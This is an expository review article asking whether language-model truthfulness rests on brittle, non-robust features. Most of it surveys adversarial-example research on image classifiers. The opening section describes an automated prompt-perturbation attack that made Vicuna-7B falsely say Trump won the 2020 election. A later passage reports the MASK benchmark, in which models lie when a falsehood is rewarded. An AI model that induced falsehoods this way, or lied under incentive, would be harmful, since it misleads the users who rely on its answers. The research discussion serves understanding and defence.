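# Does language model truthfulness rest on non-robust features? The evidence from induced falsehoods

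## What a non-robust feature is and what the claim about truthfulness requires

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to predict the next token across a very large body of human writing, and the trained model can answer many factual questions correctly. But small changes to a question can turn a correct answer into a false one. Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Lies*, asked Vicuna-7B, a small open model, who won the 2020 United States presidential election, and it answered Joe Biden. They then searched automatically for small changes to the prompt that would make a chosen false answer more likely. The search changed "me who" to "meagn" and replaced the question mark with "IF", and Vicuna-7B answered that Donald Trump had won.

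An induced falsehood is a false statement that a model makes because somebody altered its prompt, when it answers the unaltered prompt correctly. Researchers had already known of a similar error in image classifiers for about a decade. Pixel noise too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a dog for a plane. An input altered in this way to cause an error is called an adversarial example. Much early work treated adversarial examples as aberrations that better training might remove. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the noise often acts on patterns that do help to tell dogs from planes in ordinary photographs, although people cannot see them and small changes can flip them. Yao and colleagues adapted the slogan for language models, calling hallucinations "not Bugs, but Features" in their subtitle.

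If the analogy holds fully, Vicuna-7B names Biden in reply to the ordinary question partly because of patterns that no person could see in the question and that a stray token could reverse. Its truthfulness, meaning how reliably its statements match the facts, would then rest on non-robust features. Whether the experiments support that conclusion depends largely on the definition of a non-robust feature, which is less clear than the term suggests.

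### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider the simplest case, classification into two classes, where every input x has a correct label y of +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. For example, a feature could measure how furry the animal in a picture looks, or add up the values of every third pixel. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data so that features can be compared.

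A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary inputs:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

Here E is the average over inputs drawn from the data. The product is positive when f(x) and y have the same sign, so a high average means the feature predicts the label well. We call a useful feature a "cue" for short.

Robustness needs one more ingredient, a decision about which alterations count. Write Δ(x) for the set of permitted changes to x, the ones that people judge irrelevant to the right answer. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary picks the most damaging permitted change for each input separately:

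E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary inputs, but a permitted change to the input can remove or reverse that correlation.

Ordinary training is sensitive only to the first average. It adjusts a classifier to reduce its errors on the training data, and it can use any cue that helps. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well. People draw the line between robust and non-robust features by choosing Δ.

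### A numerical example

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a toy problem that shows why a classifier would rely on non-robust features even when a robust one is available. In a version with round numbers, the label y is either 1 or −1, and each input is a list of 101 values. The first value is a strong cue, which equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other hundred is a weak cue, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single weak cue matches the label only 57.9% of the time.

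Averaging the hundred weak cues cancels most of the noise. The average still has mean 0.2y, but its standard deviation falls from 1 to 1/√100, or 0.1. It has the wrong sign only when the noise runs more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is right 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong cue.

Suppose an adversary may shift every number by up to 0.4. This is less than half the ordinary scatter of one weak cue, so nobody looking at a single number would notice. But the adversary shifts all hundred weak cues against the label, and averaging doesn't cancel a shift they all share. The mean goes from 0.2y to −0.2y, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. When the label is +1, the strong cue only moves from 1 to 0.6 (or from −1 to −1.4), so it keeps its sign and is still right 90% of the time.

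| Feature, rescaled to variance 1 | Average of y · f(x) | Worst-case average | Accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cue | 0.80 | 0.40 | 90% | 90% |
| One weak cue | 0.20 | −0.20 | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| Average of the hundred weak cues | 0.89 | −0.89 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a formula for linear features like these. The worst-case average equals the ordinary average minus a penalty, which is the size of the permitted change multiplied by the feature's sensitivity to it. The penalty is 0.40 for the strong cue. For the average of the weak cues it is 1.79, twice that feature's ordinary average.

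A classifier with access to all 101 numbers does best by adding up log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. On a typical input, the strong cue contributes about 2.2 and the weak cues together contribute about 8, so the weak cues mostly determine its answer. This rule is right 98.8% of the time on ordinary inputs and 4.3% of the time after the shift. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, with these numbers, a classifier's accuracy after the shift is at most nine times its error rate on ordinary inputs. Any classifier that reaches 98.8% on ordinary inputs is therefore right at most 11% of the time after the shift.

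So high accuracy can require heavy reliance on brittle cues. The toy problem gives no evidence about whether questions in English have anything like this structure.

Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Suppose we add to the strong cue a quantity that is unrelated to the label but that the adversary can change a lot, such as the sum of a hundred pure-noise numbers divided by ten. After rescaling, the mixture has an average of 0.57 and a worst-case average of −2.55, so it counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its usefulness comes from the robust cue and nearly all its fragility comes from the noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept this criticism of the definition, but answer that such mixtures could not have produced the result of their relabelling experiment. In that experiment, they trained new classifiers on adversarial examples labelled with the wrong answers and tested them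 on ordinary images.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous", arguing that every data distribution has non-robust features under it. This objection is strong for language models. A model's log-odds for an answer are a function of the prompt, and therefore a feature. If the model is usually right, and rewording the prompt can usually reverse its answer, then this feature is useful and non-robust by definition. Saying that the model relies on a non-robust feature would then mean only that it is accurate and that rewording can change its answers, which we already knew. To be worth testing, the claim must be about a pattern in the prompts that we can identify without using the model's answers.

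### From pixels to words

The definitions also apply to text. The input x is a prompt, and the label is the true answer, coded as +1 or −1 when there are two candidate answers. The ordinary inputs are prompts as people write them. The permitted changes are those that keep the prompt's meaning, and they cause most of the difficulty in applying the definitions to text.

For images, researchers usually set a budget for how much the image can change. A common one allows each pixel to move by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe such budgets as a proxy for visual similarity. The proxy is crude, since a slight rotation exceeds the budget even though people still recognize the image. But a change within the budget leaves a dog looking like a dog, and researchers can check with simple arithmetic whether a change is within it.

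Text has no such budget. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different strings of words are never indistinguishable, and the number of edits between them doesn't show whether the meaning has changed. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *SECA* with a question that asks for the value of p in 24 = 2p. Replacing the 2 with a 3 changes only one character, but the right answer goes from 12 to 8. Asking what p is if doubling it results in 24 changes nearly every word, but the answer is still 12. The two prompts need to be equivalent, and semantic similarity scores can't establish that either, because the 2p and 3p questions are very similar.

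Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content. Rando and colleagues argue that no meaningful limit on the input exists for them, because the harmful output should never appear, whatever the user typed. Whether an answer is false, however, depends on the question, since an answer of 8 can be false for one question and true for another. An experiment on induced falsehoods therefore needs a limit on changes to the input, as an experiment on images does, and it has to state that limit in terms of meaning.

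Researchers have drawn the limit in several ways. Yao and colleagues, lacking a measure of meaning as good as a human reader, capped the number of replaced tokens, a cap loose enough that one altered question about the Second World War asks "where" instead of "when". Liang and colleagues use a second language model as a checker, which accepts a rewording only if it passes five tests:

- each version of the question logically implies the other;
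- the new version adds no information beyond the original and its answer options;
- it leaves out nothing essential;
- it preserves the meaning;
- it has the same correct answer.

The tests overlap, and the checker is itself a fallible model, though it does see the correct answer.

Morris and colleagues showed how much the choice matters by examining two well-known attacks that try to fool text classifiers by swapping words for supposed synonyms. One swap, for example, replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a description of a film. People rated whether the changes preserved meaning on a scale of 1 to 5, and the attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the pass mark of 4 ("agree"). When the researchers tightened one attack's limits on meaning and grammar to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The stricter limits may have also excluded some harmless rewordings,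 which would explain part of the fall, but a good part of the classifiers' apparent brittleness probably came from edits that changed what the text said.

Any measured worst case in text can therefore be wrong in either direction. A loose definition of "same meaning" makes features look more brittle than they are. The formula is defined by the most damaging permitted change, and because nobody can try every paraphrase of a question, a weak search can miss that change and make features look more robust than they are.

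### Truthfulness, honesty and hallucination

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish truthfulness from honesty, two standards that people often confuse. A truthful system makes only statements that are true, while an honest system makes only statements it believes. We can check truthfulness against the world, but to check honesty we need some way to find out what the system believes. Evans and colleagues add that if we enforce only honesty, a system with a strong incentive to say something false could come to believe it and so pass the check.

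*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately. It takes a model's belief to be the answer that the model gives consistently to neutral questions. It then puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, and counts a lie when the model contradicts its belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy of belief and −59.9% with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, so a result about one property does not carry over to the other.

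The altered election question caused a failure of truthfulness, but we can't tell from the output whether it also caused a failure of honesty. The stray tokens may have changed what Vicuna-7B represented as true, which would make the false answer a sincere mistake, or the model may still have represented Biden as the winner and produced the other name anyway. Brittleness also makes belief harder to measure, because Ren and colleagues record "no belief" when a model's answers to neutral questions conflict. A model whose true answers depended on the wording of the question might have few beliefs by this measure.

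Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" covers. Yao and colleagues apply it to any response at odds with the facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it for plausible falsehoods stated with too much confidence. *HalluLens* (2025) reserves it for output that conflicts with the prompt or the training data, and treats factual accuracy separately. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, counts both these conflicts and factual errors as hallucination.

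Most false statements by language models involve no tampering with the prompt, and some have causes other than brittle cues. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays. Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model that has not memorised it can only guess. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, their analysis implies that a model that has only been pretrained will be wrong on at least about a fifth of birthday questions. In such cases the model has no useful feature to rely on, robust or non-robust. The claim about non-robust features concerns the questions that a model gets right.

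### Four requirements

For a model's truthfulness to rest on non-robust features that people cannot read, some feature of its prompts has to meet four conditions.

1. It predicts the true answer on ordinary prompts, which nobody has tampered with.
2. A change that leaves the meaning of the question alone removes or reverses its correlation with the true answer.
3. People cannot read it in the prompt.
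4. The model relies on it, so that without it the model would answer fewer ordinary questions correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features in images as brittle and "thus" incomprehensible to humans. This inference works for images because if a change too faint to see can reverse a pattern, the pattern must itself be hard to see. It fails for text, where every change is visible, so evidence that a cue is brittle is not evidence that it is hidden. Suppose that, in some collection of yes-or-no questions, the ones in formal English more often have the answer "yes". Formality would then be a useful feature, and a casual paraphrase would destroy it, but any reader could see it.

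Reliance is the hardest condition to establish. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes the issue as sensitivity versus reliance, and extending the numerical example shows the difference. If each input had a 102nd number that was 0 on every ordinary input, and training happened to make the classifier multiply it by 1,000, ordinary accuracy would not change, but an adversary who could shift the number by 0.4 would control the answer completely. Under attack, this classifier would look just like one that relies on the hundred weak cues. They would differ only on ordinary inputs, where deleting the 102nd number would not change accuracy but deleting the weak cues would lower it from 98.8% to 90%. That drop of 8.8 percentage points measures how much the true answers depended on brittle cues.

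Real classifiers have both kinds of weakness. Nakkiran designed pixel noise to fool one image classifier while ten others, trained on the same task, still classified the image correctly. The noise fooled its target 98.6% of the time and had the same effect on a freshly trained classifier 0.8% of the time. Noise from the standard method succeeded 99.6% of the time and transferred in 52.1% of cases. An attack can therefore succeed almost every time while exploiting little or nothing that another model would learn from the same data. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) finds no consensus on the mechanism even for images, and argues that a major cause may be superposition, in which a network packs in more internal directions than it has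 room to keep apart. If so, the fault could lie in how a model stores what it has learned, regardless of the quality of the cues it learned from.

The paper behind the election example gives a further reason for caution about language models. Yao and colleagues prove that suitable continuous changes to the input of an attention block, the basic component of these models, can force it to produce any output. The proof assumes nothing about what the model has learned, so it applies equally to a model that answers from brittle patterns and to one that answers from the meaning of the question. A forced falsehood therefore does not show which kind of model produced it. The altered election question shows that a change in the tokens moved Vicuna-7B from a true answer to a false one. To learn why the model had originally named Biden, one has to find the pattern that the stray tokens disturbed and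 test whether it helps the model on unaltered questions.

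## Training image classifiers on adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment tested whether the patterns that attacks disturb also help a classifier label unaltered images. In a companion experiment, they removed the non-robust features from a training set to see whether ordinary training would then produce a robust classifier.

The experiments used two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has colour images, 32 pixels on each side, in ten equally common classes such as dogs, frogs and trucks. Restricted ImageNet has larger images in nine groups of animals. The main classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network. Each change to an image had a size limit, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. For CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Each image has 3,072 of these values, so a change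 of that size, spread evenly, would move each value by about 0.009, or 2.3 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

### Filtering out the non-robust features

The filtering experiment began with a robust classifier, which the researchers had trained on the worst permitted change to each image. The classifier converts an image into a list of numbers in its last internal layer, then scores each class with a weighted sum of those numbers. If the classifier is robust, the numbers should mostly reflect robust features.

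For each training image, say of a dog, the researchers picked another image at random, say of a truck. They adjusted the truck image's pixels in 1,000 small steps until the robust classifier's last layer gave nearly the same numbers as for the dog, and they labelled the result "dog". Because they had picked the truck at random, what remained of it didn't predict the label, so in principle only the features that the robust classifier used predicted it. As a control, they built a second set of images in the same way, using an ordinary classifier's last layer.

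They then ran ordinary training on each set and tested the new classifiers on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, with and without an attack.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Robust training on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training on images matched to the robust classifier | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
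| Ordinary training on images matched to an ordinary classifier | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. The control images brought no such gain, so the rebuilding procedure alone can't explain it. In a reply to critics in the online journal *Distill*, the same six researchers (Engstrom and colleagues) use the result to argue against attributing vulnerability to attack to one ingredient of training, such as the network design or the optimisation method, because the classifier came out fairly robust even with all the usual ingredients present.

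But the filtering is incomplete. The new classifier is much less robust than the one that supplied the features, and the gap widens with other attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a limit on the change to each pixel value. When an attack could change each value by up to 3 steps out of 255, the classifier trained on the filtered images got 42.2% right, compared with 83.2% for a robustly trained one. At 8 steps, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%.

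To find out why, they ran the matching procedure again on the last layer of the classifier trained on filtered images. The pictures looked much more like those from an ordinary classifier than a robust one, so the new classifier had apparently learned brittle cues from images that were supposed to lack them. The filtering experiment is good evidence that training data affects robustness, but it doesn't cleanly separate robust from non-robust features.

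### Learning from wrong labels

The relabelling experiment tests more directly whether non-robust features are useful. It has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and add faint noise until the classifier gives that class as its answer.
3. Label the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

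To a person, the photographs in the new training set look mislabeled. The researchers made two versions of the set. In the first, they chose each target class at random, so the visible content of an image had almost no relation to its label. In the second, they used the next class on the list as the target, so dogs were labeled "frog" and deer were labeled "dog". The visible content in this version predicts the label perfectly, but a classifier that learned this pattern would label real dogs as frogs.

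| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random, with matching noise | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed wrong class, with matching noise | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories it draws on are dogs. Unless the researchers balanced the groups, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. But neither relabelled set would train a classifier to favour "dog", because random labels are spread evenly across the nine groups and fixed labels give most images whichever label replaced "dog".

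The most striking result comes from the fixed-label experiment on CIFAR-10, in which every training image labeled "dog" showed a deer, plus some noise that people could hardly see. The new classifier gave the correct class for 43.7% of ordinary photographs and the shifted class, such as "dog" for a deer, for only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the noise than from the visible objects.

Ilyas and colleagues also made the noise with a robust classifier. Noise this faint seldom changes a robust classifier's answer, so it should carry few non-robust features. The new classifier then followed the visible content, matching the shifted labels 65.5% of the time and the correct ones 5.8%. The main result also held on another test set and in a replication. On a test set that other researchers had collected to resemble CIFAR-10, the classifiers trained on random and fixed labels scored 55% and 44%.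 Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

Nakkiran points out that renaming the classes in the fixed-label experiment makes all the labels correct, so that only the noise is misleading. Someone could therefore make imperceptible changes to a correctly labelled training set and teach a classifier to give a particular wrong class 43.7% of the time.

### Why fragility alone would not give this result

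We can run the experiment on the toy problem with one strong cue and a hundred weak ones. Suppose an adversary shifts only the weak cues, by 0.4 each, towards the wrong label, and we relabel the inputs with that label. The weak cues then point to the new label as strongly as they used to point to the old one. The strong cue hasn't changed, so it contradicts the new label 90% of the time. A new classifier trained on this data learns to use the weak cues correctly but the strong cue backwards. On ordinary inputs the weak cues usually outweigh the inverted strong cue, so the classifier is right 93.3% of the time.

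Suppose the adversary instead shifts only the useless 102nd number, which is 0 on every ordinary input. After relabelling, its sign always matches the new label, so a new classifier learns to rely on it. On ordinary inputs, where the number is still 0, the new classifier performs at chance, unless it has also learned to associate the other cues with the wrong labels, in which case it is right 1.2% of the time.

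A new classifier can learn about ordinary inputs only from the useful cues. Engstrom and colleagues contrast two worlds, one in which attacks exploit patterns that don't generalise and one in which they flip patterns that do. A score of 43.7% when every visible cue is misleading is very hard to explain in the first world.

Eric Wallace, another commenter in *Distill*, raised the possibility of distillation, in which the new classifier recovers what the first one had learned. Engstrom and colleagues largely agree. Their experiments work even when the new classifier has a different design, so it can't be copying the first one's internal weights. It must be learning the features that the first one used, and these would not help it classify ordinary photographs unless they predicted the classes there.

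Wallace had also shown that classifiers can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial noise. The authors' explanation is that a mediocre classifier might call a horse on grass a frog, because frogs often appear against green. A new classifier trained on such mistakes learns that green goes with frogs, which is often true. But people can see a green background, so learning from wrong labels is evidence only that a cue is useful. The claim that people can't see the cue depends on how faint the noise is.

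### Transfer between network designs

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to shared non-robust features. If two networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, noise that flips those features should fool both.

To test this, they trained five network designs on the fixed-label images, whose noise came from a ResNet-50, and measured each design's accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also trained each design normally and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The designs that learned more from the fixed-label images were also fooled more often when trained normally. The pattern held when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the intended wrong class.

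The correlation is based on only five designs, and it doesn't show what the networks share. A design that resembles ResNet-50 in any relevant way might both learn well from ResNet-50's noise and misclassify its adversarial examples. Still, the hypothesis predicted this correlation, and the experiment could have failed to find it.

### Leaked robust features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the random-label version. The noise might contain faint traces of robust features as well as non-robust ones, and the new classifier could be learning from the robust traces.

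For example, suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the noise can move it by at most 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label is 0. But the noise pushes the feature towards the assigned label in every image, so a cat labelled "dog" goes from 1 to 0.9, and a cat labelled "cat" goes from 1 to 1.1. Average agreement rises to 0.1, which may be enough for a classifier to learn that high values mean "cat", even though no image has changed class.

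Goh measured the leak using ten simple, provably robust features taken from a linear classifier. A classifier trained on the random-label images using only these features scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, which seems to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10, so the leak may account for a larger share of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound on the leak, since more complex robust features could add to it.

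With fixed labels, the leak disappears. Every cat now has the same wrong label, and the noise only reduces the robust feature's disagreement with that label from 1 to 0.9, so relying on the feature still leads to wrong answers. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.81% in this version, below the 10% expected from guessing. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the fixed-label version partly to rule out such leakage. This version provides more reliable evidence, although its accuracy is lower.

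### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran also ran the fixed-label experiment with noise that fools one classifier but almost never transfers to others. A new classifier doesn't learn from these images, which suggests that adversarial examples don't always work by flipping useful features.

| Source of the noise | Matches the correct labels | Matches the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
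| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary classifier | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, robust classifier | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, attack that does not transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

When trained on images with the non-transferring noise, the new classifier learned the visible content and little else. Engstrom and colleagues consider this support for their account of transfer, because the noise that didn't transfer also contained nothing useful to learn. The new data point lies close to the trend line through their five network designs.

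Their reply on another point is less convincing. They argue that if the noise held only a small trace of non-robust features, the new classifier would mostly follow the visible content, and in their own experiment it mostly followed the noise. But with Nakkiran's standard attack, which used a smaller network and a different limit on the noise, the classifier followed the visible content more often, 40.4% to 23.7%. Under a third limit, it followed the noise slightly more often, 33.2% to 27.3%. The new classifier learned something useful from standard noise in all three cases, but whether it followed the noise more than the visible content depended on the details of the experiment.

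Nakkiran also built a case where the data contains no plausible non-robust feature. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. Black and white are so far apart that a simple classifier can withstand very large changes to the images. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a tiny alteration. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data and became brittle by memorising the wrong labels.

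Adversarial examples come in at least two kinds, and Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each is. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output on an image before and after an attack on the original classifier. They then divided that difference by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the copies respond as if the image had really changed class, and a score near 0 means that the attack exploited a quirk of the original classifier. Crawford and colleagues call examples of the second kind "adversarial bugs".

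The mix depends heavily on the strength of the attack. On CIFAR-10, when each pixel value could change by at most 1 step out of 255, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 steps, 14.5% at 5, and 0.2% at 8, a common setting in research. Weak attacks succeed less often, and the successful ones often exploit quirks of a single classifier. Stronger attacks can use patterns that separately trained classifiers share.

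Two further results suggest that the distinction between quirks and non-robust features is real. Crawford and colleagues took images that fooled the original classifier but not the copies, and applied the small crops, rotations and colour changes routine in training. The classifier returned to the right answer on 85.7% of them. For standard adversarial examples, made with a large budget, it kept the wrong answer 95.1% of the time. They also tried a training method that makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its own weights. At 1 step, this cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to flip the shared patterns stayed at 0.38, while robust training raised it to 1.61. A method that removes many quirks can therefore leave non-robust features as brittle as before.

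The measure treats whatever the copies share as coming from the data. But the copies all have the same design and training method, so it would also count a weakness of that design as a feature of the data.

### Features that depend on the training method

The experiments so far all use supervised classification, in which a network learns from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under other training methods too. They trained networks on unlabelled images in three ways: matching two altered versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on top of each network.

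Li and colleagues used the filtering procedure to build one set of images from a robust classifier and one from an ordinary classifier. For each training method, they divided the accuracy with each set by the accuracy with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, the non-robust set kept 64.5% of the original-image accuracy under supervised training but only 7.4% under the matching method. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

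Some of that gap is unsurprising. An image in the non-robust set still looks mostly like the random photograph it started from, so training without labels does little to favour a faint pattern over the visible truck. Under the original definition, a feature only has to predict the label to be "useful", and it can do that even if some training methods don't find it. Li and colleagues also didn't test the relabelled adversarial examples, so their findings don't overturn the 43.7% result.

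Their transfer results are harder to dismiss. Adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design. If the photographs contained non-robust features that any network would find, we would expect more transfer. This matters for language models because developers pretrain them to predict text without separate labels, which is closer to filling in hidden patches of an image than to classifying images. We therefore can't assume that language models pick up brittle cues as much as image classifiers do.

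### Superposition

Superposition offers a different explanation. If a layer has to represent more properties of the input than it has dimensions, meaning separate numbers, their internal directions overlap and interfere with one another. When the network reads off property j, it gets

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over every other property i,

where a_i is the strength of property i, v_i is its direction, and v_i · v_j measures how much two directions overlap.

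Suppose fifty other directions each overlap with the direction for "plane" by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. An ordinary image activates only a few of them, so the total interference stays small. An adversary can nudge all fifty by 0.2, choosing the sign of each nudge so that the effects add up. This raises the reading for "plane" by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a plane of strength 1 would. The nudges are unrelated to planes, which would explain why adversarial noise looks meaningless.

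Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When most of the numbers are usually zero, such a network can pack in more directions. Networks that packed in more directions were generally easier to attack, and robust training reduced the packing. Nobody can directly adjust superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so there Gorton and Lewis could only compare robust and ordinary versions of one network. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activations into separate directions, reconstructed the robust versions' activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many directions as a clean image did.

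Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task where one can recompute the correct answer after any attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. They forced the network to represent the classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes, which made the representations overlap. Attacks found by an automatic search closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. The task was the same in both cases, so the vulnerability came from the compression.

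Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to occur together. When inputs were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations ran through all the classes, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. Similar data led the networks to overlap their directions in similar ways, which gave them the same weaknesses. Transfer is therefore weaker evidence for non-robust features than it seemed in 2019, and Crawford and colleagues' measure may count some interference as a feature of the data.

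The evidence from realistic classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of untargeted classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16 but some attacks still succeeded, so overlap in that layer explains little about them. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and they allow for other causes.

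Superposition might explain the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but don't test, that adversarial noise activates a mixture of useful internal mechanisms through interference, so that training on the noise strengthens those mechanisms. This explanation would need to account for how a new network, starting from random weights and trained on no correctly labelled photographs, comes to respond to the noise as the old one did. It could do so if the photographs themselves push both networks towards the same overlaps, as in the transfer experiment. The brittle patterns would then predict the right class because of the way networks compress their inputs.

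### Fragments of visible things

The noise may also be more recognisable than it looks. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They call such non-robust features entangled. On their account, a robust feature might respond to the dog's whole shape, while a non-robust one responds to a fragment of it. Non-robust features could instead pick up statistical artefacts unrelated to anything a person would notice.

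Classifiers were trained on relabelled adversarial examples, so that mainly non-robust features were available to learn. They were then tested on images rebuilt from a robust classifier's last layer, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the classifier trained on random labels scored between 21% and 23%. The classifier trained on fixed wrong labels scored between 11% and 14%, even though it had learned to associate any robust features with the wrong class. On a nine-class set, where chance is about 11%, the fixed-label classifier scored between 22% and 25%.

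These scores are modest, and the fixed-label ones on CIFAR-10 are barely above chance. The test images may also contain some leftover non-robust features, given what Crawford and colleagues found when they trained on similar images. They favour entanglement as the reason. If a robust feature is partly made of non-robust ones, then rebuilding an image to contain the robust feature will also include some of the non-robust ones.

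If features are entangled, a cue that people can't read could still reflect something they recognize. A person would see nothing in the noise alone, but the classifier might be using it as a trace of a nose or whiskers, which the same person would readily accept as evidence of a dog.

### What is established and what is disputed

There is strong evidence that some non-robust features are useful to image classifiers. Standard adversarial noise carries information about the classes of unaltered photographs, and a new network can learn that information even when the visible content of its training images suggests a different class from their labels. The objection about leakage does not undermine the fixed-label result, which other groups have reproduced in weaker form. However, some adversarial examples carry no such information, so a successful attack alone is not evidence of a useful feature.

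How much ordinary classifiers rely on these features is less certain. The relabelling experiment measures what a new classifier can learn when no better features are available, not how much of its 95.3% accuracy the original would lose without non-robust features. The robustly trained classifier scored 90.8%, which suggests a loss of four or five percentage points, though robust training changes more than the choice of features. Ordinary classifiers could still rely on non-robust features often, even though the difference is small. In the toy problem, the weak cues dominate most answers, yet removing them lowers accuracy by only 8.8 points because the classifier can use the strong cue instead.

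Researchers still disagree about where the brittle patterns come from. The patterns may be in the photographs for any network to find, depend on the training method, or arise when networks compress what they have learned. Several of these explanations could be true. The relabelling experiment can't distinguish between them, but it is valuable partly because its main conclusion, that the noise carries useful information, doesn't depend on which are correct.

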